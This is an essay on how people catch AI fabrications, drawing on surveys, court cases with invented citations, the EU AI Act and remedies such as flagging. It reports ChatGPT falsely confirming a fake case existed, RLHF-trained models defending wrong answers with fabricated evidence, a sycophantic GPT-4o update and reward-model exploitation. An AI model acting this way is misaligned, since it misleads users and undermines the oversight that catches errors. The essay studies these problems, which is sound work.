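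Catching an error doesn't always make people more suspicious. About half of the participants said hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Participants answered the survey only once, and some lost trust while taking it, so the results can't show whether such a loss lasts. Knowing that would help to distinguish truth-default theory from Street's.

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students what hallucinations they had encountered and how they identify them. Of the 96 useful comments about identification, slightly more than half described an impression of the answer, most often that it was illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Others mentioned answers that were too long, too general or off topic, answers without sources, and odd behaviour such as repetition.

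The remaining 46% described some form of verification. In about 70% of these cases, students consulted another source, such as lecture slides or a textbook, or ran the code. In the other 30%, they went back to the same model, for instance by repeating the question or asking how confident it was.

The wording of the question may have affected this division. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked students how they identify hallucinations in general. The students might have mentioned evidence more often if asked about a particular error they had caught, as participants in Masip and Herrero's study of human lies did when asked about a particular lie.

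App reviews come from people who weren't taking part in a study. Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, collected 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps from 2022 to 2024. They narrowed these to about 20,000 by searching for words about AI and then for phrases such as "made up" and "makes no sense". Two researchers read 1,000 of the remaining reviews and confirmed 350 reports of hallucinations. The most common types were factual errors (38%), nonsensical or irrelevant output (25%) and invented information (15%).

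Massenon and colleagues estimate that 1.75% of the 20,000 app reviews reported hallucinations. That equals the 350 such reports found in the 1,000 reviews they read, divided by all 20,000, which assumes that the 19,000 unread reviews contained none. They describe the 1,000 reviews both as the ones their software ranked highest and as a random sample within each type of app. The 1.75% is a minimum if the reviews were the highest-ranked, but the estimate should be 35% if they were chosen at random.

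The search was also likely to miss reports that described an error without using any of the listed phrases. The ranking favoured angry reviews with low ratings, so it is unsurprising that the confirmed reports were unusually negative.

### Comparing the reports with the theory

Most of the signs that users mention fit one of the five triggers in truth-default theory.

| Trigger | Examples from the surveys and reviews |
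|---|---|
| Motive | Almost none; one student described extra details meant to make users believe false information |
| Demeanour | Big words, needless length, repetition, agreeing with everything the user says |
| Incoherence | An event that was first on Saturday and then on Tuesday; illogical explanations |
| Conflict with known facts | Paris as the capital of England; answers that "contradicted common sense" |
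| Third-party warning | The example of a hallucination that Ryser and colleagues showed to participants |

Incoherence or conflict with known facts triggered many of the reports, and motives triggered almost none. The theory would predict this for a source that usually has nothing to gain. The two common triggers are hard to separate, though. An engineer may call an answer "illogical" because it conflicts with something she knows about circuits, and someone without that knowledge might see nothing wrong with it.

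Third-party warnings may be rare in these studies partly because the researchers asked how people identified errors themselves. Such warnings can have a strong effect. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, one participant who saw a warning felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given them, though the warning didn't show which of those answers were false.

Missing sources only partly fit the list, because users who notice that an answer lacks evidence have a reason to check it but no sign that it is false. An invented reference would remove that reason to check.

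### Why these reports cannot give a catch rate

Like the students who kept a diary of lies, users can report only the fabrications they caught. Someone who remembers catching three may have received four, for a catch rate of 75%, or 30, for a rate of 10%. The experience would feel much the same in both cases.

The finding that 68% of users have met a hallucination therefore says little about how good they are at noticing them. If everyone has the same catch rate *c* and has received *n* fabrications, and each catch is independent of the others, the share of people who have caught at least one is

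1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The 68% figure would require a catch rate of about 43% if each person encountered two fabrications, but only about 2% if each encountered 50. Nearly all daily chatbot users could therefore report catching a fabrication even if they missed almost all the others.

The reported types of error are an equally selective sample. Nearly a quarter of the students' comments about hallucination concerned wrong or non-existent sources. Shoufan and Esmaeil attribute the prominence of these errors to how easy they are to check, not necessarily to how common they are. Computer engineering students also noticed many errors in code, which they understand and can run. They may have received just as many false answers about history or medicine without noticing.

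Some of the reports may also be false alarms. In these surveys and reviews, nobody checked whether the answers users rejected were wrong.

Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing survey answers with chat logs. To calculate a catch rate, researchers would also need experts to mark the fabrications in those logs before anyone asked the users what they had noticed. Researchers could then use browsing records, with the users' consent, to see who looked up a marked claim, and interviews to learn who doubted it without checking.

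## Documented cases: who found the fabrication and how

Surveys depend on what users remember noticing, but when a fabrication reaches a court or the news, judges and journalists often record who noticed it, when and how. These public cases are not a representative sample, but they can test the hypothesis that someone other than the user usually discovers the fabrication, either by looking up a source or by already knowing the subject.

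### A lawyer who couldn't find his own case

In *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023), a federal judge in New York described how invented court decisions had reached him. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases showing that it was not too late to sue, and cited them in a submission of 1 March 2023. Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, read the submission for style and signed it without looking up any of the cases.

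Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases and that the few they had found did not support the argument. The judge also searched without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz did not admit where they came from until 25 May, 12 weeks after the first submission.

Schwartz himself already had good evidence of the problem. He had searched for the full text of one decision, *Varghese*, and failed to find it, but cited it anyway. He told the judge he had assumed that it was unpublished or hard to access, and said, "I just never thought it could be made up". He could more easily blame his firm's legal database for the missing case because its coverage of federal cases was limited and he had confirmed two of ChatGPT's other cases there.

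Schwartz's explanation fits truth-default theory, in which people can go back to believing a message after a weak trigger for suspicion. But he gave it while trying to avoid a penalty, and Castel rejected part of it. Castel found that both lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements, so Schwartz may have had doubts much earlier than he admitted.

At some point Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two major legal databases. In one sworn statement, Schwartz presented this answer as an assurance that had misled him. In a later one, he said it had confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable.

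The text of *Varghese* obviously contradicts itself. It starts with a woman suing over a man's death, then turns to another man's complaint that an airline had refused to let him board. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". But the court received this text only in April, after Avianca's lawyers had already discovered the fabrication using only the citation, which led to no case they could find.

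### Eight months in the High Court

The London ruling *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (Sweeting, 2026) describes a much slower discovery. Two people were appealing against extradition to Romania. On 3 June 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), arguing for extradition, submitted a document that cited two nonexistent cases. The CPS later said that AI had probably produced the citations and that the lawyer who reviewed the document had not checked it properly.

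Nine days later, a junior barrister included the same two cases in a second document. In Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, the barrister Matthew Lee calls this a cascade. The court also had the papers when it gave permission to appeal in September, and it didn't notice the error either.

On 3 February 2026, a week before the hearing, the appellants' lawyers told the CPS that they could not find the cases in the usual databases. The CPS apologised, and in a letter of 3 March it said that its own barristers had not noticed the problem until the appellants' lawyers raised it. In June it corrected that account. A junior prosecution barrister had also failed to find the cases, and had told the CPS shortly before the appellants' lawyers did.

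The prosecution had left the two cases out of its written argument of 2 February without explaining why. If the appellants' lawyers had not complained, the court might never have learned that the cases were false, or that someone on the prosecution side had found this out. The official account of who discovered the fabrication was wrong at first, so accounts of how other fabrications were discovered need some caution too.

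### Two false cases in a dispute over a dog

*California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints much of the ruling in *Torres Campos v. Munoz*. After a divorce, Torres wanted shared custody of the family dog. Munoz's lawyer, Bonar, rejected the request in a letter that cited two nonexistent cases. Torres's lawyer did not notice and then drafted the court's order, which cited both cases against her own client. The court approved it.

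Torres's lawyer didn't report that the cases were invented until after he had appealed. Bonar replied that both were valid. For one of them, she gave a date and two more references, all false. When the appeal court asked for a copy of that case, she admitted that it didn't exist. She said that because the citations were in the court's records, she had assumed someone had already checked them.

It is uncertain whether AI invented the original citations. Munoz had found one of them in an article on Reddit, and nobody established where the article's author got the citation. Bonar conceded that some of the false details may have come from AI tools she was using. Each person who repeated the citation made it look more credible to the next. The court's order also contained it, so a reader who checked there would have found it.

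### A consultancy report for the Australian government

In December 2024 an Australian government department commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department published the report on 4 July 2025, and the report's errors became known in August, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

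Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the fabrications, which neither the consultants nor the department had noticed before publication. He found more than a dozen invented points attributed to his own colleagues, Accounting Times reports. He then alerted the media, according to Newsday (2025).

The department posted a corrected version in October. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, report that it removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. The original also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee (about US$290,000).

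According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte acknowledged in the new version that it had used an OpenAI model, but maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's substance. The admission doesn't prove that AI invented every false reference, though this is the most likely explanation. A month after the refund, Fortune reported that a Deloitte report for a Canadian government also contained fabricated research.

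### Testing the hypothesis

| Case | Who submitted the fabrication | Who reported it | What exposed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Mata's lawyers | Opposing lawyers | Failed searches | 2 weeks |
| *Tobosaru* | Prosecutors | A barrister on their own side, then opposing lawyers | Failed searches | 8 months |
| *Torres Campos* | Munoz's lawyer | Opposing lawyer | The cases did not exist | Until the appeal |
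| Deloitte | Consultants | An outside academic | Familiarity with colleagues' work | 1–2 months |

These cases mostly support the hypothesis. In each, someone other than the person who first relied on the false material identified it. In a more recent example, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised in April 2026 for AI errors in an emergency motion it had filed in a bankruptcy case, after another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed them out (Insurance Journal, 2026).

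People discover everyday lies in a similar way, and the students in the diary study had not suspected most of the lies they discovered. Lawyers may not need to suspect anything either, since they have to read the cases their opponents cite to respond to them. In *Tobosaru*, both sides found the problem in the days before the hearing, when they needed the cases for their arguments.

The students had usually discovered everyday lies that someone had told them, but most of the AI users in these cases learned of the fabrication from someone else, after they had passed it on under their own names.

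When a user passes a fabrication on, motive also becomes a reason for doubt again. An opposing lawyer knows that a lawyer who cites a precedent wants to win. LoDuca had no such reason to distrust a colleague he had known for decades.

But opposing lawyers don't always check citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, they apparently learned of the fabrications only when the court raised them. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, the court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes both cases and quotes Thomas Wilkinson, a lawyer on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, who says that lawyers used to double-check opponents' citations mainly when something about them seemed off. That habit misses invented cases whose citations are well formed.

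In another appeal, the judges noticed at least three apparently invented cases while preparing for the hearing, and one judge asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised them, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case described in Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court*, both sides filed hallucinated citations and the court found them. These cases fit the hypothesis because someone other than the user found the fabrications, but they also show that an opponent does not always provide a check.

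Other cases fit less well, because a user can find evidence of a fabrication and keep quiet about it, so the first person to report one is not always the first to know. In 2023 a Colorado lawyer named Crabill discovered a problem with his citations before a hearing, but he did not tell the court and falsely blamed an intern, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. Schwartz also had evidence before his opponents did, if he searched for *Varghese* before the first submission.

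Discovering a fabrication doesn't always lead to a correction. Volokh's *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case"* (2026) reports that in *H.C. v. Contreras*, a lawyer promptly told the trial court that a case cited by the other side was fictitious, but the judge relied on it anyway. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.*, opponents found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lawyer responsible then submitted more false citations, some of them in his answer to the court's questions about the first ones.

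### What the court database can show

The largest collection of such cases is a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025. It contained 149 cases that June and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it contained 2,334 by late November 2026.

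The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

Delays in recording cases may explain part of the decline. The database grew by 1,644 cases between mid-December 2025 and late November 2026, but the four quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. If those figures go by the date of the decision, about 250 of the additions were older decisions that Charlotin had not yet found or entered. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

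Newer ChatGPT models have not consistently fabricated fewer legal citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the models, up to the end of 2025. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

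The older models mostly cited famous cases, while the newer ones cited more cases per document and chose more obscure ones. This makes fabrications harder to spot from memory alone. An experienced lawyer may realise that a supposed landmark ruling doesn't exist, but would have to look up a minor one.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and, with some exceptions, has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. The fields Vaquill lists for each entry include the type of party, the AI tool and the penalty, but not who found the fabrication. Working out what share of the fabrications judges, opponents or the users themselves discovered therefore requires reading the decisions.

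The best available summary is a general observation by journalists in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, which reports that opposing lawyers often point out the false cases and judges sometimes find them. A Stanford CIS analysis of 114 American cases covers only errors identified by opponents or the court. It found that 90% of the law firms involved were small or had a single lawyer. Such firms may make more of these errors, or larger firms may catch more of them before filing.

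People without a lawyer make up the largest group. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 British entries, some of them only suspected AI errors, and 64% involve people representing themselves. Lee warns that such figures describe his collection and don't show which group makes more errors.

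### Discoveries that leave no record

The public cases favour the hypothesis partly because fabrications that users catch are less likely to become public. If a lawyer looks up a chatbot's citation, finds nothing and deletes it, no court will write about the fabrication.

Public cases can show how other people find the fabrications that users miss, but not how often users miss them. If chatbots gave a group of lawyers 100 invented cases, the lawyers might catch 70 before filing, and opponents and judges might find 15 of the remaining 30. The public record would then contain 15 discoveries, none of them by a user, even though users had made 70 of the 85. The real numbers are unknown, and users may catch far fewer.

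Fabrications that nobody discovers are also absent from the record, and are probably more common outside the courts. Opposing lawyers are paid to find weaknesses in each other's arguments and can gain from finding a false citation. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an October 2025 ruling in which the court awarded a lawyer fees for dealing with the other side's citation errors and barred that side from replacing the false cases with real ones. In *Noland*, by contrast, the court refused to award fees to the lawyers who had missed the fabrications. Nobody had hired Rudge to check Deloitte's report, and most reports never have a reader who knows the supposed authors personally.

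Even in court, errors can go unnoticed for years. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson ran their automated citation checker on briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models came into use, and it found several errors. These may have been minor, such as a wrong page number, but opponents and judges had every reason to read the briefs closely.

Court cases also over-represent the fabrications that are easiest to expose. A legal citation refers to one document, and its absence from a complete database is strong evidence that it doesn't exist. If Schwartz had instead asked ChatGPT for the heat content of coke and put 28.0 in his submission, Avianca's lawyers would have had no missing document to report.

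## Users as an oversight layer

An oversight layer is one of several safeguards meant to stop an AI system's errors before they do harm. Developers test their models, some companies run automatic checks on the answers, and the reader is usually the last safeguard. No opposing lawyer is likely to look up a figure such as 28.0 million Btu for a ton of coke, as one might look up a case citation, so the reader may be the only safeguard left.

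Developers, courts and lawmakers give users three jobs: to catch errors before acting on them, to report errors so the developer can fix them, and to answer for any they miss. A user can do one of these without the others. For example, a lawyer might delete an invented case without reporting it, or miss the case, cite it and be fined.

### Disclaimers and legal duties

All three jobs appear in the notices that companies attach to their chatbots. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell collected several of these notices in 2023 and 2024 for *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, and companies may have reworded them since. In May 2024, ChatGPT's notice was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, also asked for reports: "You can help make Bard better by leaving feedback." Microsoft told users of Bing's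 chatbot to use their own judgement and double-check the facts before making decisions, which implies that users are responsible for those decisions and their consequences.

A notice alone doesn't determine who is legally responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge penalised the lawyers who cited ChatGPT's invented cases. But lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, so the ruling is little guide to an ordinary user's responsibility. Some courts, as in *Noland*, also expect the other side to catch errors.

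A company can be liable too. Wachter and colleagues describe a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions, which they consider very similar to a language model's answers. They found that EU law contains few duties to tell the truth, and that most of these apply only to particular sectors, professions or state institutions. They propose a new duty for companies that provide language models, partly because subtle inaccuracies in a confident tone can convince experts as well as laypeople.

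Such a duty would place responsibility on the party that can do the most to reduce errors. But it would need a workable standard of truth for disputed questions, and a company that feared liability might make its models refuse questions they could have answered correctly.

### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems) to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and "remain aware" of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a psychological bias.

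These rules don't bind anyone yet. The timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, has two dates for high-risk systems:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products

The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Only one of those standards had appeared by October.

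Most chatbot users will remain outside Article 14 even then. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include scoring exams, sorting CVs and rating people's credit. The organisation using the system chooses the overseer, whereas a buyer who asks a chatbot about coke oversees it only in the informal sense implied by the disclaimers.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 requires only the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias, even though the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, which controls workload, training and working conditions. They see a considerable risk that providers will just add a notice, and argue that the duty should require measures that reduce the bias. Enforcement would also be difficult, because one wrong decision doesn't prove bias and the correct decision is often unknown.

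A notice about automation bias would be as general as the chatbot disclaimers. Article 14 sets a much stronger requirement for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### From doubt to a caught fabrication

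To catch a fabrication in ordinary use, a reader usually has to doubt it, decide to check it, and find evidence that it is false. The catch rate is then

P(doubt) × P(check, given doubt) × P(success, given a check).

Suppose that a fabrication triggers doubt 10% of the time, that doubt leads to a check half the time, and that a check succeeds 80% of the time. The catch rate is

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.04.

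If we assume that 10 of every 100 fabrications raise a doubt, five lead to a check and four are caught, the catch rate is 4%. No experiment has yet measured all three steps in the same people, but under these assumptions, the catch rate would improve most if more fabrications raised a doubt. With the other rates unchanged, it would rise to 5% if every check succeeded, 8% if every doubt led to a check, and 40% if every fabrication raised a doubt.

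The formula leaves out two things. Some people routinely check important claims even when they have no particular doubt, so their catch rate is higher. And a check that finds a problem doesn't help if the reader ignores the result, as Schwartz did when he couldn't find *Varghese*.

### One reader or a hundred

A catch rate of 4% sounds hopeless, but it can be enough when many people see the same fabrication. If 100 users see it and each has an independent 4% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one does is

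1 − (1 − 0.04)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.98.

If the model generated it for one user, the chance stays at 4%.

Deloitte's published report had many readers, and it took only one who knew the supposed authors' work to expose it. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a fabricated detail may appear in only one conversation. Popular questions are somewhere in between, because a model may give many people the same wrong figure.

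Even with a 98% chance that at least one of the 100 users catches the fabrication, an average of 96 miss it. If they see it one after another, about 24 accept it before the first person catches it. That person's discovery helps the others only if it reaches someone who can correct the answer.

Few users send such reports. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, found that 372 users gave a thumbs up or down to only about 0.6% of roughly 36,000 turns. People who have just caught an error may be more willing to respond. But if 4% of users catch an error and one in ten of those reports it, each user has a 0.4% chance of producing a report. The chance of at least one report from 100 users is then about 33%, and it takes around 1,000 users to reach a 98% chance.

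The independence assumption matters even more. Suppose that 80% of fabrications are so plausible that no user catches them, while each user has a 20% chance of catching any of the rest. The average catch rate is still 4%, but the chance that at least one of 100 users catches a given fabrication is about 20%, because additional users don't help with the plausible ones. An invented fuel value is probably one of these unless a user is an engineer or has a reference table.

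A reporting system therefore works best for errors that many people see and some of them can recognise. Developers could make it useful for more errors by grouping reports about similar questions. One report of an invented journal article won't protect a user who receives a different one, but 50 reports could show the developer that the model fabricates references in a particular field. To find that pattern, the developer needs to know which claim was wrong and how the user found out, and a thumbs-down provides neither.

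### When fabrications become rare

People who seldom find errors tend to look less carefully. In a related finding, called the low-prevalence effect, people searching for targets such as weapons in X-rayed luggage miss a larger share of them when the targets are rare than when they are common. Nobody has established how strongly this applies to people reading AI answers, most of whom aren't looking for errors.

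Checking less can also be sensible. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is false, *s* the chance that a check exposes a false claim, *L* the loss that this would prevent, and *c* the cost of the check. A check is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

If a two-minute check catches 80% of false claims, it is worth doing on a claim with a 10% chance of being false when the error would waste more than 25 minutes of work. If the chance is 1%, the error would have to waste more than four hours.

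Better models can leave people worse off if people trust them more and stop checking, but whether this happens depends on how many fabrications they were catching before. If readers catch 4% of fabrications, an average of 9.6 out of 10 get through. A better model that produces only one fabrication leaves these readers better off even if they stop checking altogether. But a law firm that looks up every citation and catches 80% of the invented ones lets through only two out of 10. If a better model produces three and the firm stops checking, all three get through.

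More reliable models are therefore a greater danger to organisations with good checks than to casual users. Such an organisation could insert known errors into the material its staff review and count how many they find. This would give it an actual catch rate, which surveys and conversation logs cannot provide.

### Ratings as a training signal

Developers use people's opinions to train models as well as to find faults. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people can't tell fabrications from true answers, the reward model can't learn the difference from their judgements.

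Suppose a model receives one point for a thumbs-up, loses one for a thumbs-down and gets nothing for "I don't know". Users give a thumbs-up to every answer unless they discover that it is wrong. With a catch rate of *c*, an answer that is certain to be false earns

(1 − *c*) − *c* = 1 − 2*c*

points on average. At a catch rate of 4%, that is 0.92 points, nearly as much as a correct answer. Declining becomes the better choice only if users catch more than half of all fabrications. Real users may be even harder on refusals than this, since participants in the 2026 experiment by Nahar and colleagues were less satisfied with refusals than with fabrications.

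In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved more of the wrong outputs.

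| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on similar tasks | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or fabricated evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

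Other researchers later found serious problems with the set-up. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) reports that the reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The model in training saw stories cut so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When the researchers gave both models the full stories, used a newer base model and made other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

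Wen and colleagues argue, in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that withholding the story imitates real supervision, in which people don't have time to check long sources. This is debatable for professional training, where a developer can give its raters the source and enough time, but quite realistic for chatbot users. Someone who rates an answer about coke without looking up the figure has no more information than a reward model that was never given the story. The 2024 results are therefore poor evidence about RLHF in general, but they illustrate what could happen if a developer relied on ratings from people who hadn't checked the answers.

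The critics accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products. The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI began to withdraw three days after its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, among other changes. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together had weakened the signal that kept such behaviour in check, and that the ratings had probably made the behaviour worse.

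User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided to release the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because people who tried it in a small test liked it. The model's fault was excessive agreement rather than fabrication, but the two overlap when a model supports a user's mistaken belief, which is when users are least likely to object.

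In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a version of a social chat product that the developers' reward model preferred to its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons based on user traffic. After its release, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a preference above 65% as a warning that the model is exploiting flaws in the reward model. Their goal was engagement rather than truth, but a reward model that can't reliably predict what people enjoy is unlikely to be better at detecting falsehoods that people can't see.

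User feedback is still useful, but it is dangerous to treat a user's satisfaction as a measure of accuracy. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes a broader case for user feedback, and has a model revise its answers either with a user's specific feedback or from the conversation alone. A comment such as "that case isn't in the database" gives the developer a claim to check, and the developer can safely train on the result once someone has checked it.

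### Comparing remedies by the step they change

The table uses the same assumed figures to compare remedies. It starts with 100 fabrications that a model would otherwise present to users and counts those that neither the user nor the remedy stops. The best detector that Ren and colleagues tested found 65% of hallucinations, and two rows use that figure. The other effects are guesses, so better data could change the order of the rows.

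| Remedy | Step it changes | Assumed effect | Fabrications not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96 |
| General warning | Doubt | Doubt rises from 10% to 15% | 94 |
| Links to evidence | Check and its success | 80% of doubts lead to a check, and 95% of checks succeed | 92 |
| Flags on specific claims | Doubt | Software flags 65% of fabrications, and users doubt all of these | 73 |
| Abstaining model | Before the answer | The model declines instead of fabricating half the time | 48 |
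| Automated fact-checking with removal | Replaces the user | Software removes 65% of fabrications | 34 |
| Required check | Skips doubt | Users check every claim | 20 |

General warnings and links do little to help users catch fabrications, because 85–90% of fabrications still raise no doubt. In a 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a warning helped only slightly, and the participants were already judging accuracy. People also rarely open links. Links would be more useful combined with flags, which create the doubt that makes someone want to look.

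Required checks stop the most fabrications in this comparison, but they take a lot of time. If 5 of 100 claims are false and each check takes two minutes, a reader spends 200 minutes to catch four of the five, or 50 minutes per fabrication caught. If only one claim in 200 is false, the same detection rate means more than eight hours per fabrication caught. A required check can also become a formality, as LoDuca's review did in *Mata*. Requiring checks therefore makes most sense for a few claims that are easy to verify and likely to cause serious harm if wrong, such as legal citations and drug doses.

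When a model abstains instead of fabricating, users have no fabrication to catch. But it will sometimes decline a question it would have answered correctly. Users also have to tolerate being refused, and a company that judges its models by user satisfaction may be reluctant to make refusals more frequent.

### When people overrule the software

In the table, flagging and automated removal use equally accurate software, but flagging leaves more than twice as many fabrications in place because someone still has to check each flagged claim. Research on lie detection suggests that people may also dismiss correct flags.

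Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people ten written statements each about experiences such as an operation or a car accident. Half of the statements were deceptive. Each came with a verdict and a confidence score from a fictitious AI lie detector, and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The researchers set the detector's accuracy at 89% for one group and 54% for the other, and told each group its figure.

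With the accurate detector, participants separated lies from truths with an AUC of 0.76, below the detector's own 0.90, so they would have done better to copy it. With the inaccurate detector, they scored 0.57 against its 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. Loconte and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which an algorithm was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

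Participants departed most from the detector when it classified a statement as a lie. On a 100-point scale, they moved its lie verdicts about 19 points towards truth on average, but its truthful verdicts only about five points towards deception. They also departed further from confident verdicts than from less confident ones. The scale may partly explain this second result, because a verdict at either end can be moved in only one direction. It doesn't explain why people with an 89% accurate detector did so much worse than the detector alone.

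Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. People overestimate their ability to spot lies, and they hesitate to accuse someone because a false accusation is serious. The hesitation hardly applies to a flag on a chatbot's answer, since nobody is being accused. The overconfidence could apply in full, especially to users who think they can tell when a chatbot is making things up. The participants also couldn't investigate the statements, whereas a user who sees a flag can often look up the claim. If users dismissed a third of the correct flags in the table, the number of fabrications not stopped would rise from 73 to 81.

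People might be less likely to dismiss a flag that comes with an explanation. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 American adults social media posts that an AI system or human fact-checkers had labelled false. Some labels cited contradicting evidence, some pointed to suspicious wording, and some gave no reason. Participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally and preferred some explanation to none, according to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*. They understood the labels based on evidence better than those based on wording.

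Evidence is also a better basis than wording for flagging AI fabrications, because wording is such a weak cue. But Liao and colleagues measured trust in the fact-checker, and the posts contained news headlines. A label that people trust may not lead them to check, and their trust would be misplaced if the label were wrong. Even the best detector in Ren and colleagues' test raised many false alarms.

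Fact-checking software can also make subtler mistakes. Wachter and colleagues recorded in 2024 that Google's help page for Gemini described a button that searches the web for content related to an answer. Google warned that the button might mark a statement as supported when the page it had found contradicted it, and told users to read the page themselves.

Removing claims automatically avoids the problem of ignored flags, but it takes the decision away from users and deletes true statements along with false ones. It suits cases where software can check a claim almost perfectly, for example by looking up a citation in a complete database. When the software is often wrong, flagging the claim and showing the evidence does less harm.

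### What users know that developers don't

Users can contribute more to oversight than their low catch rate suggests, because they know what an answer is for. A chatbot's developer can't tell whether someone wants the heat content of coke for a pub quiz or for a contract worth millions, and would have to treat both requests alike. The user can look up the figure for the contract and skip the check for the quiz.

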